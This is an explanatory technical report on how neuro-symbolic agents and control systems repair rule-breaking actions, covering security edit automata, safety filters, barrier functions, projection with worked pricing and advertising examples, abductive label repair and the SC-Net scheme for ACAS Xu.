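# Repairing invalid actions in neuro-symbolic agents instead of rejecting them

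## What does it mean to repair an invalid action?

A neuro-symbolic agent combines a learned component, usually a neural network or a language model, with a symbolic component that applies explicit rules. The learned component can find promising actions in situations for which nobody wrote instructions, but it gives no guarantee about any single action, so the rules are there to provide one. The learned component will eventually propose an action that breaks a rule, and the designer must decide in advance how the system will respond. It can reject the action, request another, or repair it. To repair an action, the symbolic component changes it into one that obeys the rules, and the system carries out the changed version.

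Repairing invalid actions predates neuro-symbolic agents. Computer-security researchers developed a theory of monitors that edit a program's actions in the early 2000s, and control engineers build devices that adjust a machine's commands while it runs. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Akarlar (2025) explicitly contrasted repair with rejection for language-model agents. Akarlar's system, Chimera, sets prices for a simulated online shop. Its symbolic module repairs invalid actions because, Akarlar argues, an autonomous agent must produce something valid even in situations unlike its training data.

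### One proposal, four responses

Most such agents have the same four parts. A learned proposer suggests an action, which this report calls a proposal until it has been checked. A specification holds machine-readable rules about which actions are valid in which states. A validator decides whether the proposal meets the specification, and an executor carries out the actions that pass, for example by changing a price in a database or moving a robot's legs. Repair needs one more function. In Chimera, one function checks an action and returns a list of violations, and a second takes the same inputs and returns a corrected action with a list of the changes. Many systems have only the first function. These flag-and-block guardrails detect and stop an unacceptable output but don't offer a replacement.

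Whether an action is valid depends on the state in which it is taken. In *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026), a language model controls a simulated four-legged robot. The model translates a spoken-style command into a 17-bit word that encodes gait, speed, turning and posture, and a symbolic module called a shield passes the word on or corrects it. Galloping is valid on flat ground but invalid on slippery ground. Some rules also depend on history, such as one that forces a stop when the robot has been slipping for several steps, so the shield must keep a record of the relevant past.

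Suppose a product sells for $80. Chimera's specification limits price increases to 50% a week, but the language model proposes 60%, which would bring the price to $128. The validator finds the violation, and up to this point every design works the same way.

| Response | What happens to the 60% proposal | What the executor carries out |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The validator refuses it and supplies no other action | No change: the price stays at $80 |
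| Regeneration | It goes back to the model, with or without reasons, for a new attempt | Whichever later attempt passes, perhaps a 45% rise to $116, perhaps a price cut |
| Masking | It never arises, because the model can choose only among permitted changes | The model's choice within the limits, which need not be 50% |
| Repair | The symbolic module changes 60% to 50% | A rise to $120 |

Rejecting a price change is also a pricing decision, even though it looks cautious, because it leaves the old price in place. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly count "taking no action" among the available actions. This makes little difference for a shop, but doing nothing may be the most dangerous option for a robot in mid-stride.

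Regeneration leaves the decision to the model, but it is unclear when a valid attempt will arrive, so the designer still has to specify what happens when the attempts run out. Masking and repair both guarantee that the executor receives a valid action. Masking removes the invalid options before the model chooses, while repair changes the action afterwards, and this can lead to different outcomes. If masking rules out 60%, the model might choose 30% and spend more on advertising. Repair would instead reduce the 60% to 50% and keep whatever advertising budget the model had chosen to go with a 60% rise.

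Repair has two main forms. Replacement substitutes a valid action that need not resemble the proposal, and projection picks the valid action closest to it. Cutting 60% to 50% is projection. If the shop's replacement rule were "keep last week's price", the executor would do exactly what it does after a rejection, so replacement and rejection are not always distinct in practice. Descriptions of real systems sometimes blur these categories too. Akarlar describes the repair function as moving an action to the nearest valid point, but describes invalid actions in the control flow of the same system as "discarded and replaced". The safest way to classify a system is by what reaches the executor and which component picked it.

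A system can also combine these responses. In one version of Rodríguez and Sánchez's robot, the shield corrects the action immediately, and the language model that plans the next command then receives an explanation of the correction.

### Valid, safe and wanted

If the repair code is correct, a repaired action is valid under the specification. Being valid does not guarantee that the action is safe in the world or that it does what the proposer or the user intended.

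Suppose the model proposed the 60% rise because the supplier had raised the unit cost from $50 to $125 that morning. At $128, the shop would still earn $3 on each sale. The rule module has not received the new cost, and it cuts the rise to 50% to satisfy the limit on weekly changes. The new price of $120 also passes the rule against selling below cost, because the module checks it against the old cost of $50. The shop now loses $5 on each sale. The repaired action is valid, but it defeats the purpose of the proposal, which was to cover the new cost.

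Claiming that an action is safe requires much more than a rule check. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, an action is verified safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and leaves at least one further action that keeps the system safe. The calculation is designed to overestimate what could happen, so it rules out some harmless actions but never approves a dangerous one, as long as the underlying model covers the real system's behaviour. Krasowski and colleagues also note that engineers often settle for "legal safety", which does not count unavoidable accidents that others cause, so a car that meets this standard can still be in a crash.

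The user's intent is harder to check because it is usually not in the specification. Rodríguez and Sánchez tested their robot on commands that made no sense as locomotion, such as "Show us how nervous you are". Over 40 simulated runs on each of four robot types, the translation model never produced a malformed action. The experimenters counted 123 unsafe cases without the shield and none with it. The experiment scored safety, speed and stability, but not whether the movement was a reasonable response to the command, and it is hard to see how it could have.

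Many designers use the size of the change as a proxy for intent, on the assumption that altering the action as little as possible should preserve most of what the person wanted. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses this approach for drivers in AI-assisted motorsport, with a module that minimally modifies the driver's actions and contains no explicit model of the driver's intentions. But even a minimal change can defeat the person's intent. In the pricing example, the smallest change the rule allows is a cut from 60% to 50%, which turns a small profit into a loss.

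### Monitors that halt and monitors that edit

Computer-security researchers faced the same design choice a generation earlier, with untrusted programs instead of learned models. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. One of his example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor to the second state, which has no transition for sending, so the monitor terminates the program if it then tries to send a message.

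Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "nothing bad ever happens". A violation of such a policy shows up after finitely many steps, and no later step can undo it. A halting monitor cannot make anything good happen. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the policy forbids the seller to do anything except deliver the service. A seller who stops after taking the money obeys this policy even though the customer gets nothing.

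He also considered alternatives to termination. In a footnote he calls substituting an acceptable step for an unacceptable one "not materially different" from termination. He also discusses notifying the program of its error so that it can try another step, which amounts to regeneration. Notification does not work for every policy, because sometimes no acceptable next step exists and the program must be halted. Repair has the same limit, since it needs at least one valid action to substitute. His indifference between halting and substituting makes sense because he was asking which policies a monitor can enforce, but the difference is large for anyone who also cares whether the program finishes its work.

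Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, took up that difference. They treated the monitor as a machine that reads the sequence of actions a program attempts and writes out a possibly different sequence. They distinguished four kinds by their powers:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue.
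- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can do all of these.

Their main example is a market in which anyone who takes a number of apples must pay for that number. A monitor that can only suppress actions has no good option when a customer takes an apple before paying. The customer may never pay if it allows the action, but dropping the action may spoil an honest purchase, since payment may be the next step. An edit automaton drops the action provisionally and puts it back if the customer pays.

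An edit automaton can enforce any property that a computer can check on a single sequence of actions, by suppressing actions until the sequence so far is valid and then releasing them. This result depends on the monitor being allowed to wait. If the monitor must pass on each valid action before it sees the next, and the program may attempt actions in any order, all four kinds of automaton enforce exactly the safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues note that this stricter requirement is often the right one for interactive programs, which need a result from one action before they can continue. An agent that calls a tool and reads the reply before its next move works the same way, so its monitor loses much of the theoretical power of editing.

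### What the theory leaves open

Ligatti and colleagues judged a monitor by two principles. Here σ is the sequence of actions the program attempts, σ′ is the sequence the monitor outputs, and P is the policy.

- Soundness: P(σ′) holds. Every output obeys the policy.
- Transparency: if P(σ) holds, then σ′ is equivalent to σ. Behaviour that was already valid keeps its meaning.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A monitor that ignores the program and always outputs the same harmless sequence, or nothing at all, is sound. Transparency rules that monitor out because it would overwrite valid behaviour too. But transparency applies only when the program's behaviour was already valid. Repair deals only with cases where σ breaks the policy, so transparency places no constraint on σ′.

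Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime*, explain that monitors can repair the same invalid sequence in very different ways and still all be sound and transparent. Suppose a policy requires a program to eventually close every file it opens, and a program opens and closes several files properly but leaves the last one open. A monitor could add the missing close, or remove the last opening and everything done with that file. It could also delete all the properly closed pairs, or output a valid sequence unrelated to anything the program did.

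The gap appears even in the theory's own main example. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, compared the automaton that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker had drawn by hand for the apple market with the one that their general theorem constructs for the same policy. The theory treats the two as equivalent, and on valid input they agree, up to the order of taking and paying. They differ when a customer takes one apple, browses without paying, and later pays for two apples and takes them. The hand-drawn automaton issues a warning and lets the later purchase through, while the constructed one outputs nothing, because no opening part of the sequence is valid. Some of the difference may come from how Bielova and Massacci read the policy, since the original gave it only in English and they had to formalize it themselves.

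*Towards Practical Enforcement Theories* (Bielova, Massacci and Micheletti, 2009) describes a hospital system for dispensing drugs in which a doctor forgets to enter a research protocol number. A security automaton, or even an edit automaton, would stop all requests by all doctors for all drugs. This output obeys the policy, but no patient or doctor would call it safe or wanted.

This work has produced two remedies. Bielova and Massacci (2011), in *Predictability of Enforcement*, proposed a third principle alongside soundness and transparency, which they summarise as "no surprises on bad input". They model it on continuity in calculus, where a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Clipping a price rise at 50% passes this test, because proposals of 50% and 51% both raise an $80 price to $120. Rejection fails it, because the 51% proposal leaves the price at $80.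 The other remedy is to rank the possible corrections. The system of Taleb and colleagues generates every modification that the monitor is allowed to make, discards those that break the policy, and picks the highest-scoring one that remains. The user supplies the ranking separately from the policy, which is useful because a specification normally defines only which actions are allowed, not which correction is best. Projection chooses the best correction using a measure of distance, and someone has to choose that measure.

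### Filters, guardrails and "neural network repair"

The word "filter" can mislead readers of this literature. In control engineering, a safety filter usually changes the action, whereas a spam filter or a chatbot's content filter lets some things through and blocks others. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, describes a safety filter as checking each command and "modifying or replacing unsafe actions". *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) lists three typical components: a monitor that scores the risk, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions (which a spam filter lacks), and a mechanism that determines when and how the fallback applies.

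Control engineers have a concept closely related to transparency. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines a filter's "inactive set" as the states in which it leaves the proposed command unchanged, and compares three designs by the size of that set. A larger set means fewer interventions under the same kind of guarantee. Unlike transparency, which is a yes-or-no requirement, the size of the inactive set can be used to compare how much filters interfere.

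*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) brings the two usages together by applying the control engineers' definition to language-model agents. It observes that existing guardrails for language models typically have a monitor but no recovery policy to determine what happens after the monitor raises an alarm. The term "guardrail" doesn't always refer to a monitor alone, though. Rodríguez and Sánchez use it for their shield, which corrects actions.

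The word "repair" can also cause confusion, because "neural network repair" in machine learning usually means changing a trained network's weights so that it stops producing some faulty output. Action repair leaves the weights alone and corrects each action before it reaches the executor. Cutting the 60% rise to 50% doesn't change the pricing model. Given the same prompt and the same market next week, the model may well output 60% again, and the symbolic module will have to cut it again.

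## How is an invalid numeric action turned into a valid one?

Cutting a 60% price rise to 50% is an easy repair because only one number is wrong and it has to go down. Most numeric actions have several parts, so many different corrections can satisfy the same rule. Suppose the agent also plans the shop's advertising and proposes to spend $8,000 on search ads and $6,000 on video ads this week, but the specification caps the total at $10,000. The repair module has to cut at least $4,000. It could take the full $4,000 from one channel, split the cut between the two, or stop advertising altogether, and the cap gives no reason to prefer any of these options.

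### The safe action set

Krasowski and colleagues describe the possible corrections in a common notation. It starts from a safety function φ, which takes a state s and an action a. The function returns 1 if the validator can verify that the action is safe in that state, and 0 otherwise. The safe action set contains every action that passes:

Aφ(s) = { a : φ(s, a) = 1 }

For the shop, this set is a triangle whose corners are spending nothing, spending $10,000 on search, and spending $10,000 on video. Every point in the triangle is a permitted pair of budgets. The proposal lies beyond the edge that joins the two $10,000 corners.

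Because φ is conservative, a repair module that uses this set will change some harmless proposals.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) divides methods for computing φ into two broad types, explicit and implicit. With an explicit method, engineers define the set of safe states in advance, and the running system only checks whether the next state is in that set. An implicit method simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over. In the shop, this would test whether the business could still pay its bills if it spent the proposed amounts this week and nothing afterwards. Explicit checks tend to be faster, but it is hard to define the safe set without making it needlessly small.

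### Replacement and ranked proposals

Replacement leaves a valid proposal alone and otherwise substitutes the output of a replacement function ψ:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

The function ψ takes only the state as its input, so in a given state it would return the same output for a proposal of $8,000 and $6,000 as for a proposal of $50,000 and $0.

Krasowski and colleagues found two versions of ψ in the literature. One draws an action uniformly at random from the safe action set. For the shop, these draws would average about $3,333 per channel, well below what the cap allows. The other uses a fallback action, which here means spending nothing on either channel. A fallback doesn't require knowing the rest of the safe action set, so it is the only feasible choice when there is no time to compute that set. Replacement is crude, but it did better on average than projection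 in Krasowski and colleagues' training benchmark.

A designer can keep more of the model's judgment by asking it for several proposals. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the learned system give the shield a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses its own only if every entry fails. Suppose the advertising agent ranks $8,000 and $6,000 first, $7,000 and $5,000 second, and $5,000 on each channel third. If only the third plan is safe, the shield executes it. The agent made that plan itself, so the two budgets were at least chosen together. A longer list makes it less likely that the shield will have to choose an action itself.

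Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield before the agent starts, by treating safety as a game. The environment chooses what happens, the system chooses an action, and the system loses if it reaches an unsafe state. The shield permits an action only if the system can still avoid losing afterwards, whatever the environment does. In their running example, a water tank must stay below 100 litres. Once opened, the inflow valve must stay open for at least three seconds and may let in 2 litres a second. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank to 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve at any level above 93.

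Even this small problem leads to a game with 602 states. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to construct such a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, which confines the method to small problems.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation. The proof doesn't cover which action the shield substitutes. If the proposal fails and there is no list, the construction substitutes a safe action that is "arbitrary but fixed", which can be very different from the one proposed.

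### Projection and the choice of distance

Projection uses the proposal a as well as the state, and picks the closest valid action â:

executed action = the â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

Distance is usually Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The shortest route from the advertising proposal to the cap is at right angles to the edge of the triangle, so the module takes the same amount from each channel. The excess is $4,000, so each channel loses $2,000, and the shop spends $6,000 on search and $4,000 on video.

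When a proposal breaks a single linear limit, this calculation needs no search. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) gives the formula for a limit of the form g·a ≥ b:

corrected action = a + ((b − g·a) / ‖g‖²) g

The shop's cap fits this form with g = (−1, −1) and b = −10,000. The fraction comes to 4,000 / 2, so the formula subtracts $2,000 from each budget. When there are several limits, correcting for one can break another. If the agent proposes $12,000 for search and $1,000 for video, the formula for the cap alone gives $10,500 and −$500, but the shop cannot spend a negative amount. The closest valid plan is $10,000 for search and $0 for video. The robot filter has two limits, so it works through four cases (neither limit matters, only the first does, only the second does, or both do) and uses the matching formula.

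Other measures of distance give other answers. Suppose the shop has promised its video partner a steady campaign, so the designer counts squared changes to the video budget four times as heavily. The module now minimises

(search − 8,000)² + 4 (video − 6,000)²

subject to the same cap. At the best point, shifting one more dollar of cuts from one channel to the other must bring no improvement. This happens when the cut to search is four times the cut to video. The cuts still have to total $4,000, so search loses $3,200 and video loses $800, which leaves $4,800 and $5,200.

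Many people would instead shrink both budgets by the same proportion. Multiplying each by 10/14 gives about $5,714 and $4,286. This is also a projection if distance is measured by dividing each squared change by the amount originally proposed and adding the results.

The table compares the results. Its last two columns show the sum of the squared changes, in thousands of dollars, first with equal weights and then with video weighted four times as heavily.

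| Method | Search | Video | Changes, equal weights | Changes, video × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest point, equal weights | $6,000 | $4,000 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Closest point, video × 4 | $4,800 | $5,200 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Proportional scaling | $5,714 | $4,286 | 8.2 | 17.0 |
| Fallback | $0 | $0 | 100.0 | 208.0 |

The fallback preserves nothing of the agent's proposal. In the other repairs, the distance measure determines which part survives. Equal weights preserve the $2,000 gap between the channels, and proportional scaling preserves their ratio of four to three. A heavier weight on video preserves most of the video budget, but video then gets more than the channel the agent wanted to favour.

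Choosing units also means choosing a distance measure, even if the designer never thought about distance. If an action combines an advertising budget with a price discount, the module has to compare a change in dollars with a change in percentage points. Recording the budget in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would make the same cut a thousand times smaller numerically, and the projection would then take far more from the budget and far less from the discount.

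In *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, Lin and Xu (2026) propose taking the weights from the agent's estimate of long-term reward. Reinforcement-learning systems often learn a function Q(s, a) that predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Near the proposal, some changes to the action reduce Q sharply while others hardly affect it. Lin and Xu measure this curvature and give more weight to the changes that reduce Q more. They prove that the weighted projection finds the best action in the whole safe set if Q is exactly quadratic and the proposal is its peak. In the shop, if the predicted loss of profit follows the last column of the table, equal weights would lose 20 units of profit, compared with 12.8 for the weighted version.

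The choice of weights does not affect the safety guarantee, because the module always picks from the safe action set. Lin and Xu tested their method on a simulated drone that had to follow a path past an obstacle. Both versions of projection avoided the obstacle and needed a similar amount of computation, but the weighted version stayed closer to the path near the obstacle. The simulation is a weak test of the guarantee, since it let the filter relax the safety constraint slightly when necessary. The method also depends on a good estimate of Q around the proposed action, which an agent that has just proposed something invalid may not have.

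A more direct approach would ignore distance and search the safe action set for the action with the highest Q-value. Lin and Xu acknowledge that this could in theory give the optimal policy, but the search is generally too slow for real-time use.

### How often each action gets carried out

A learned policy usually assigns probabilities to actions, and each method changes the resulting distribution in its own way. Suppose that in some state the advertising agent proposes one of four plans (search first, then video):

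- $5,000 and $3,000, with probability 50%
- $2,000 and $6,000, with probability 10%
- $8,000 and $6,000, with probability 25%
- $7,000 and $5,000, with probability 15%

The last two break the cap. Masking removes them and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If π(a | s) is the original probability of action a, the masked probability is

πₘ(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s), where the sum runs over all a′ in Aφ(s)

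Here the valid plans have a combined probability of 60%, so masking divides 50% and 10% by 0.6.

| Method | $5,000 and $3,000 | $2,000 and $6,000 | Other executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 50% | 10% | 40%, spread evenly over the triangle |
| Fallback | 50% | 10% | 40% at $0 and $0 |
| Closest-point projection | 50% | 10% | 40% at $6,000 and $4,000 |
| Masking | 83% | 17% | None |

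Projection moves both invalid plans to the same point on the cap. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and it mainly matters for training. In general, as Krasowski and colleagues explain, projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe action set, so the system carries out borderline actions far more often than the policy would have chosen them. A fallback concentrates the same probability on one cautious action. Masking preserves the agent's original five-to-one preference among the valid plans.

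Masking works less well for continuous quantities. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a version that rescales the full range of actions to fit within the safe range, but it requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. If the budget for each of two channels can run from zero to $10,000, the centre is $5,000 on each, which already uses up the $10,000 cap. The largest safe box around that centre is a single point, so every proposal would become $5,000 and $5,000. Projection still works here, even though the safe range is a triangle.

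### Where the constraint comes from

So far the $10,000 cap has been a fixed number in the specification. For a moving machine, the limit on the next action usually depends on the current state, so the repair module has to recalculate it at every step. Control engineers have two standard ways of calculating the limit, and both can also produce the shop's $10,000 cap.

The first is a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. Suppose the shop pays for advertising from an account that it must never overdraw, and let h be the balance. The action must then satisfy

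ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses, is to multiply h by a constant. With $40,000 in the account and a constant of 0.25 per week, the balance may fall by at most $10,000 a week. Once the balance is down to $20,000, the limit is $5,000. The closer the account gets to zero, the more slowly the shop may spend, so the account never runs out.

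Earlier barrier conditions required ḣ ≥ 0 in every safe state, so the shop's balance could never fall and it could spend nothing without new income. Ames and colleagues regard the newer condition as minimally restrictive because, under mild assumptions, any safe set that some controller can maintain has a barrier function of this type.

In many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so the barrier condition is a linear limit on the action, like the advertising cap. Closest-point projection then becomes a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Finding h is the hard part. Krasowski and colleagues note that it is especially difficult around moving obstacles, and that the work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

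The guarantee can also weaken because the formula assumes continuous adjustment, while a digital controller acts at intervals. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026) warn in *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* that continuous-time guarantees do not carry over directly. The discrete version of the formula compares the next state with the present one. In the shop, next week's balance would have to be at least 75% of this week's, which again allows $10,000.

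A barrier filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) considers controllers that would bring a machine to its target from any starting point. If a filter makes the smallest safe change to each action, the machine may settle somewhere else and never reach the target.

The second approach is model predictive control, which tests an action by planning several steps ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, built a predictive safety filter on this idea. Given a proposal a, the filter looks for a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that solves

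minimise ‖a − a₀‖ subject to s₀ = s, sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ), every sᵢ and aᵢ within its limits, and sₙ in T

Here f is a model that predicts the next state, and T is a terminal set of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter executes only a₀ and plans again at the next step. It plans the later actions to show that a safe path to T exists.

Suppose the shop has $40,000, reliably earns $2,000 a week, and owes $36,000 in wages at the end of the third week. After payday its income covers its costs. Without any advertising, the shop would have $46,000 when the wages fall due. Spending $14,000 this week would leave $32,000, which is $4,000 short even if it bought no more advertising. The filter therefore finds no safe plan that begins with the proposal. The safe first step closest to the proposal is to spend $6,000 on search and $4,000 on video, then nothing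 on advertising for two weeks. This time the $10,000 limit follows from the wages due in three weeks and isn't written into any rule.

A predictive filter needs an accurate model, a terminal set and enough time to solve the planning problem at every step. If it finds no solution, it follows the rest of its last successful plan. Krasowski and colleagues note that robust versions of the method are often limited to linear models for fast systems, and that moving obstacles are difficult to include. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

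### Where projection breaks down

The advertising example has a unique closest plan because the triangle is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two valid plans contains only valid plans. Suppose instead that the shop may advertise on only one channel each week. If the agent proposes $7,000 for each channel, dropping search and dropping video are equally close to the proposal. With one more dollar for search, the module drops video, and with the extra dollar on video instead, it drops search. A one-dollar difference in the proposal therefore decides where $7,000 goes, which is the sort of surprise that Bielova and Massacci wanted monitors to avoid.

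Markgraf and colleagues assume a convex safe action set so that each proposal has exactly one repair. They consider this a mild assumption because engineers usually construct a convex set that fits inside the true safe set in practice. This excludes some valid actions. In the one-channel shop, the largest convex sets that fit each cover a single channel, so the designer would have to rule out the other in advance.

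Obstacles cause the same problem for robots. A robot can pass a box on the left or on the right, but a path halfway between the two goes through the box. Paredes Salazar and colleagues explain that a solver that searches all the options is slow, while one that searches only nearby can return an action that violates the constraint. They instead select one convex piece of the safe set at each step, based on the current state, and project the action onto it. This makes the problem easy to solve and preserves the safety guarantee, but the robot must stay within the selected piece until the selection changes, even if a better action lies outside it.

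Another option is to sample candidate actions and choose the closest one that passes a safety test. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) does this for robot tasks, using a learned safety score that doesn't give the safe set a simple shape for exact projection. For a block-stacking task, the filter generates 200 candidates, half of them small random variations of the proposed action and half from a policy trained for safety. It discards those that score too low and executes the remaining candidate closest to the proposed action. If none passes, the robot executes the safety policy's average action, even if that action also fails the test. Sampling works for a safe set of any shape, but the candidates may not include the true closest action, and the safety of the result depends on the score's accuracy.

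Projection also needs a distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that one may be impossible to define for discrete actions. An advertising agent might choose between pausing the campaign, changing the target audience and hiring an agency. Numbering these options 1, 2 and 3 doesn't make hiring an agency closer to changing the audience than to pausing the campaign. Replacement and ranked lists still work because neither uses distance.

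Even when the closest action is unique and easy to find, it normally lies on the boundary of the safe action set, with no margin for error. The repaired advertising plan spends exactly $10,000, so if the search platform bills 1% more than its budget, the shop goes $60 over the cap. In experiments with simulated machines, Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could make projected actions unsafe or leave the optimisation problem without a solution.

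They also found that projecting onto the boundary often leaves a much smaller safe action set at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can shrink it to almost nothing. In the wage bill example, the shop has $32,000 after spending $10,000 in the first week and receiving $2,000. Two more weeks of income will bring that to exactly $36,000, so the only valid advertising budget for the second week is zero. Had the module used the fallback in the first week, the shop would still have had $10,000 to spend in the second.

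Some researchers conclude that a filter should not simply choose the closest valid action. Krasowski and colleagues cite Fisac and colleagues' argument that, in uncertain real-world conditions, a robot performs better if the filter replaces an unsafe action with the one that takes the robot furthest from danger. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting the unsafe action to a point some distance inside the boundary of the safe actions. The system could learn this distance. Wabersich and Zeilinger build margins into the planning problem by tightening the filter's limits to allow for the growing uncertainty of its predictions.

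A margin leaves room for error, but it also changes some valid actions. If the shop's module projects onto a limit of $9,500, the original proposal becomes $5,750 and $3,750, which leaves room for a billing error. But the module would also cut a proposal of $5,000 and $4,900 to $4,800 and $4,700, even though that proposal obeys the real cap.

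## How are invalid labels, plans and tool calls corrected?

When an action consists of symbols, such as labels, digits or named steps, a repair module usually has no natural distance to minimise. It can gradually reduce an advertising budget until it meets the cap, but there are no intermediate values between "turn right" and "turn left". The module can count how many symbols it changes, but several valid repairs often change the same number of symbols.

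Suppose a network reads a handwritten sum as 3 + 5 = 9. This breaks the rules of arithmetic, so at least one digit must be wrong. Changing one digit can give 3 + 5 = 8, 4 + 5 = 9 or 3 + 6 = 9. These repairs are all valid and equally small, so arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one over another.

The network's confidences can break the tie, because a digit-reading network normally assigns a probability to every digit an image might show. Suppose it gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 1% chance of being a 4. The second image has a 60% chance of being a 5 and a 35% chance of being a 6, and the last has an 80% chance of being a 9 and a 15% chance of being an 8. Each reading's score is the product of its digits' probabilities.

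| Reading | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 = 9 (invalid) | 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 | 0.432 |
| 3 + 6 = 9 | 0.90 × 0.35 × 0.80 | 0.252 |
| 3 + 5 = 8 | 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.15 | 0.081 |
| 4 + 5 = 9 | 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.80 | 0.005 |

The module picks 3 + 6 = 9, the valid reading with the highest score. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Abductive Learning*, give the general rule. If S is the set of readings that fit the rules, the module selects the reading z in S that minimises

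1 − p₁(z₁) × p₂(z₂) × … × pₘ(zₘ)

where pᵢ(zᵢ) is the network's probability for symbol zᵢ in position i. The rule comes from abductive learning, a family of methods that combine a neural network with abduction, which means reasoning backwards from a known result to the facts that would explain it.

The network's scores in effect serve as a distance measure. Changing the 5 to a 6 divides the score by 1.7, changing the 9 to an 8 divides it by 5.3, and changing the 3 to a 4 divides it by 90. The rule doesn't count changed digits, so it can select a repair that changes more of them. If the network had scored 2 almost as high as 3 on the first image and 7 almost as high as 9 on the last, the rule could have selected 2 + 5 = 7.

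The tie-break is only as reliable as the confidences. If the writer wrote 3 + 5 = 8, with an 8 that looks like a 9, the repair made the reading valid but increased the number of wrong digits from one to two. Larger problems allow more wrong repairs. In an example from *Curriculum Abductive Learning*, the images show two two-digit numbers whose sum is known to be 86. Of the 87 readings that fit this sum, only one matches the images.

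### Reordering a classifier's answers

A classifier scores every possible label and normally outputs the one with the highest score. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-correcting network, or SC-Net, which repairs invalid outputs by rearranging the scores.

Leino and colleagues' main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no change needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original system was a 2-gigabyte lookup table, too large for many aircraft, so researchers compressed it into 45 small neural networks. The compression introduced errors, and 36 of the networks break at least one safety rule. Leino and colleagues argue that flagging a violation and aborting isn't acceptable here, because the aircraft needs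 an answer in real time.

Each rule in their scheme is a pair ⟨P, Q⟩. P is a condition on the input, and Q is a requirement on the order of the scores, built from comparisons joined by "and" or "or". One ACAS Xu rule covers an aircraft that is directly ahead and approaching. In that case, clear of conflict must not have the highest score. If y₀ is its score and y₁ to y₄ are the others, then Q is

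y₀ < y₁ or y₀ < y₂ or y₀ < y₃ or y₀ < y₄

The rule forbids one answer on top but doesn't determine which of the other four should replace it. Leino and colleagues add a layer to the end of the network, which works as follows:

1. It checks the scores against every rule whose condition holds for the current input. If the scores pass, it leaves them alone.
2. If they fail, it rewrites the active rules as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of comparisons that would satisfy all the rules.
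3. It moves to the front any alternatives that allow the network's top answer to stay on top.
4. It takes the first alternative without a contradiction. To find contradictions, it draws an arrow from each label to every label that must score lower. A loop of arrows would mean that a label had to score lower than itself.
5. It ranks the labels in an order that respects the arrows and hands out the original scores in that order, highest first.

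Another ACAS Xu rule requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Leino and colleagues work through a case that violates this rule, where the layer has selected the alternative "clear of conflict scores higher than weak right".

| Advisory | Original score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
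| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

The aircraft still receives "weak left". Swapping the scores of "clear of conflict" and "strong left" would have been a smaller repair that also satisfied the rule. The layer is meant to preserve the original order, but it guarantees only the top answer.

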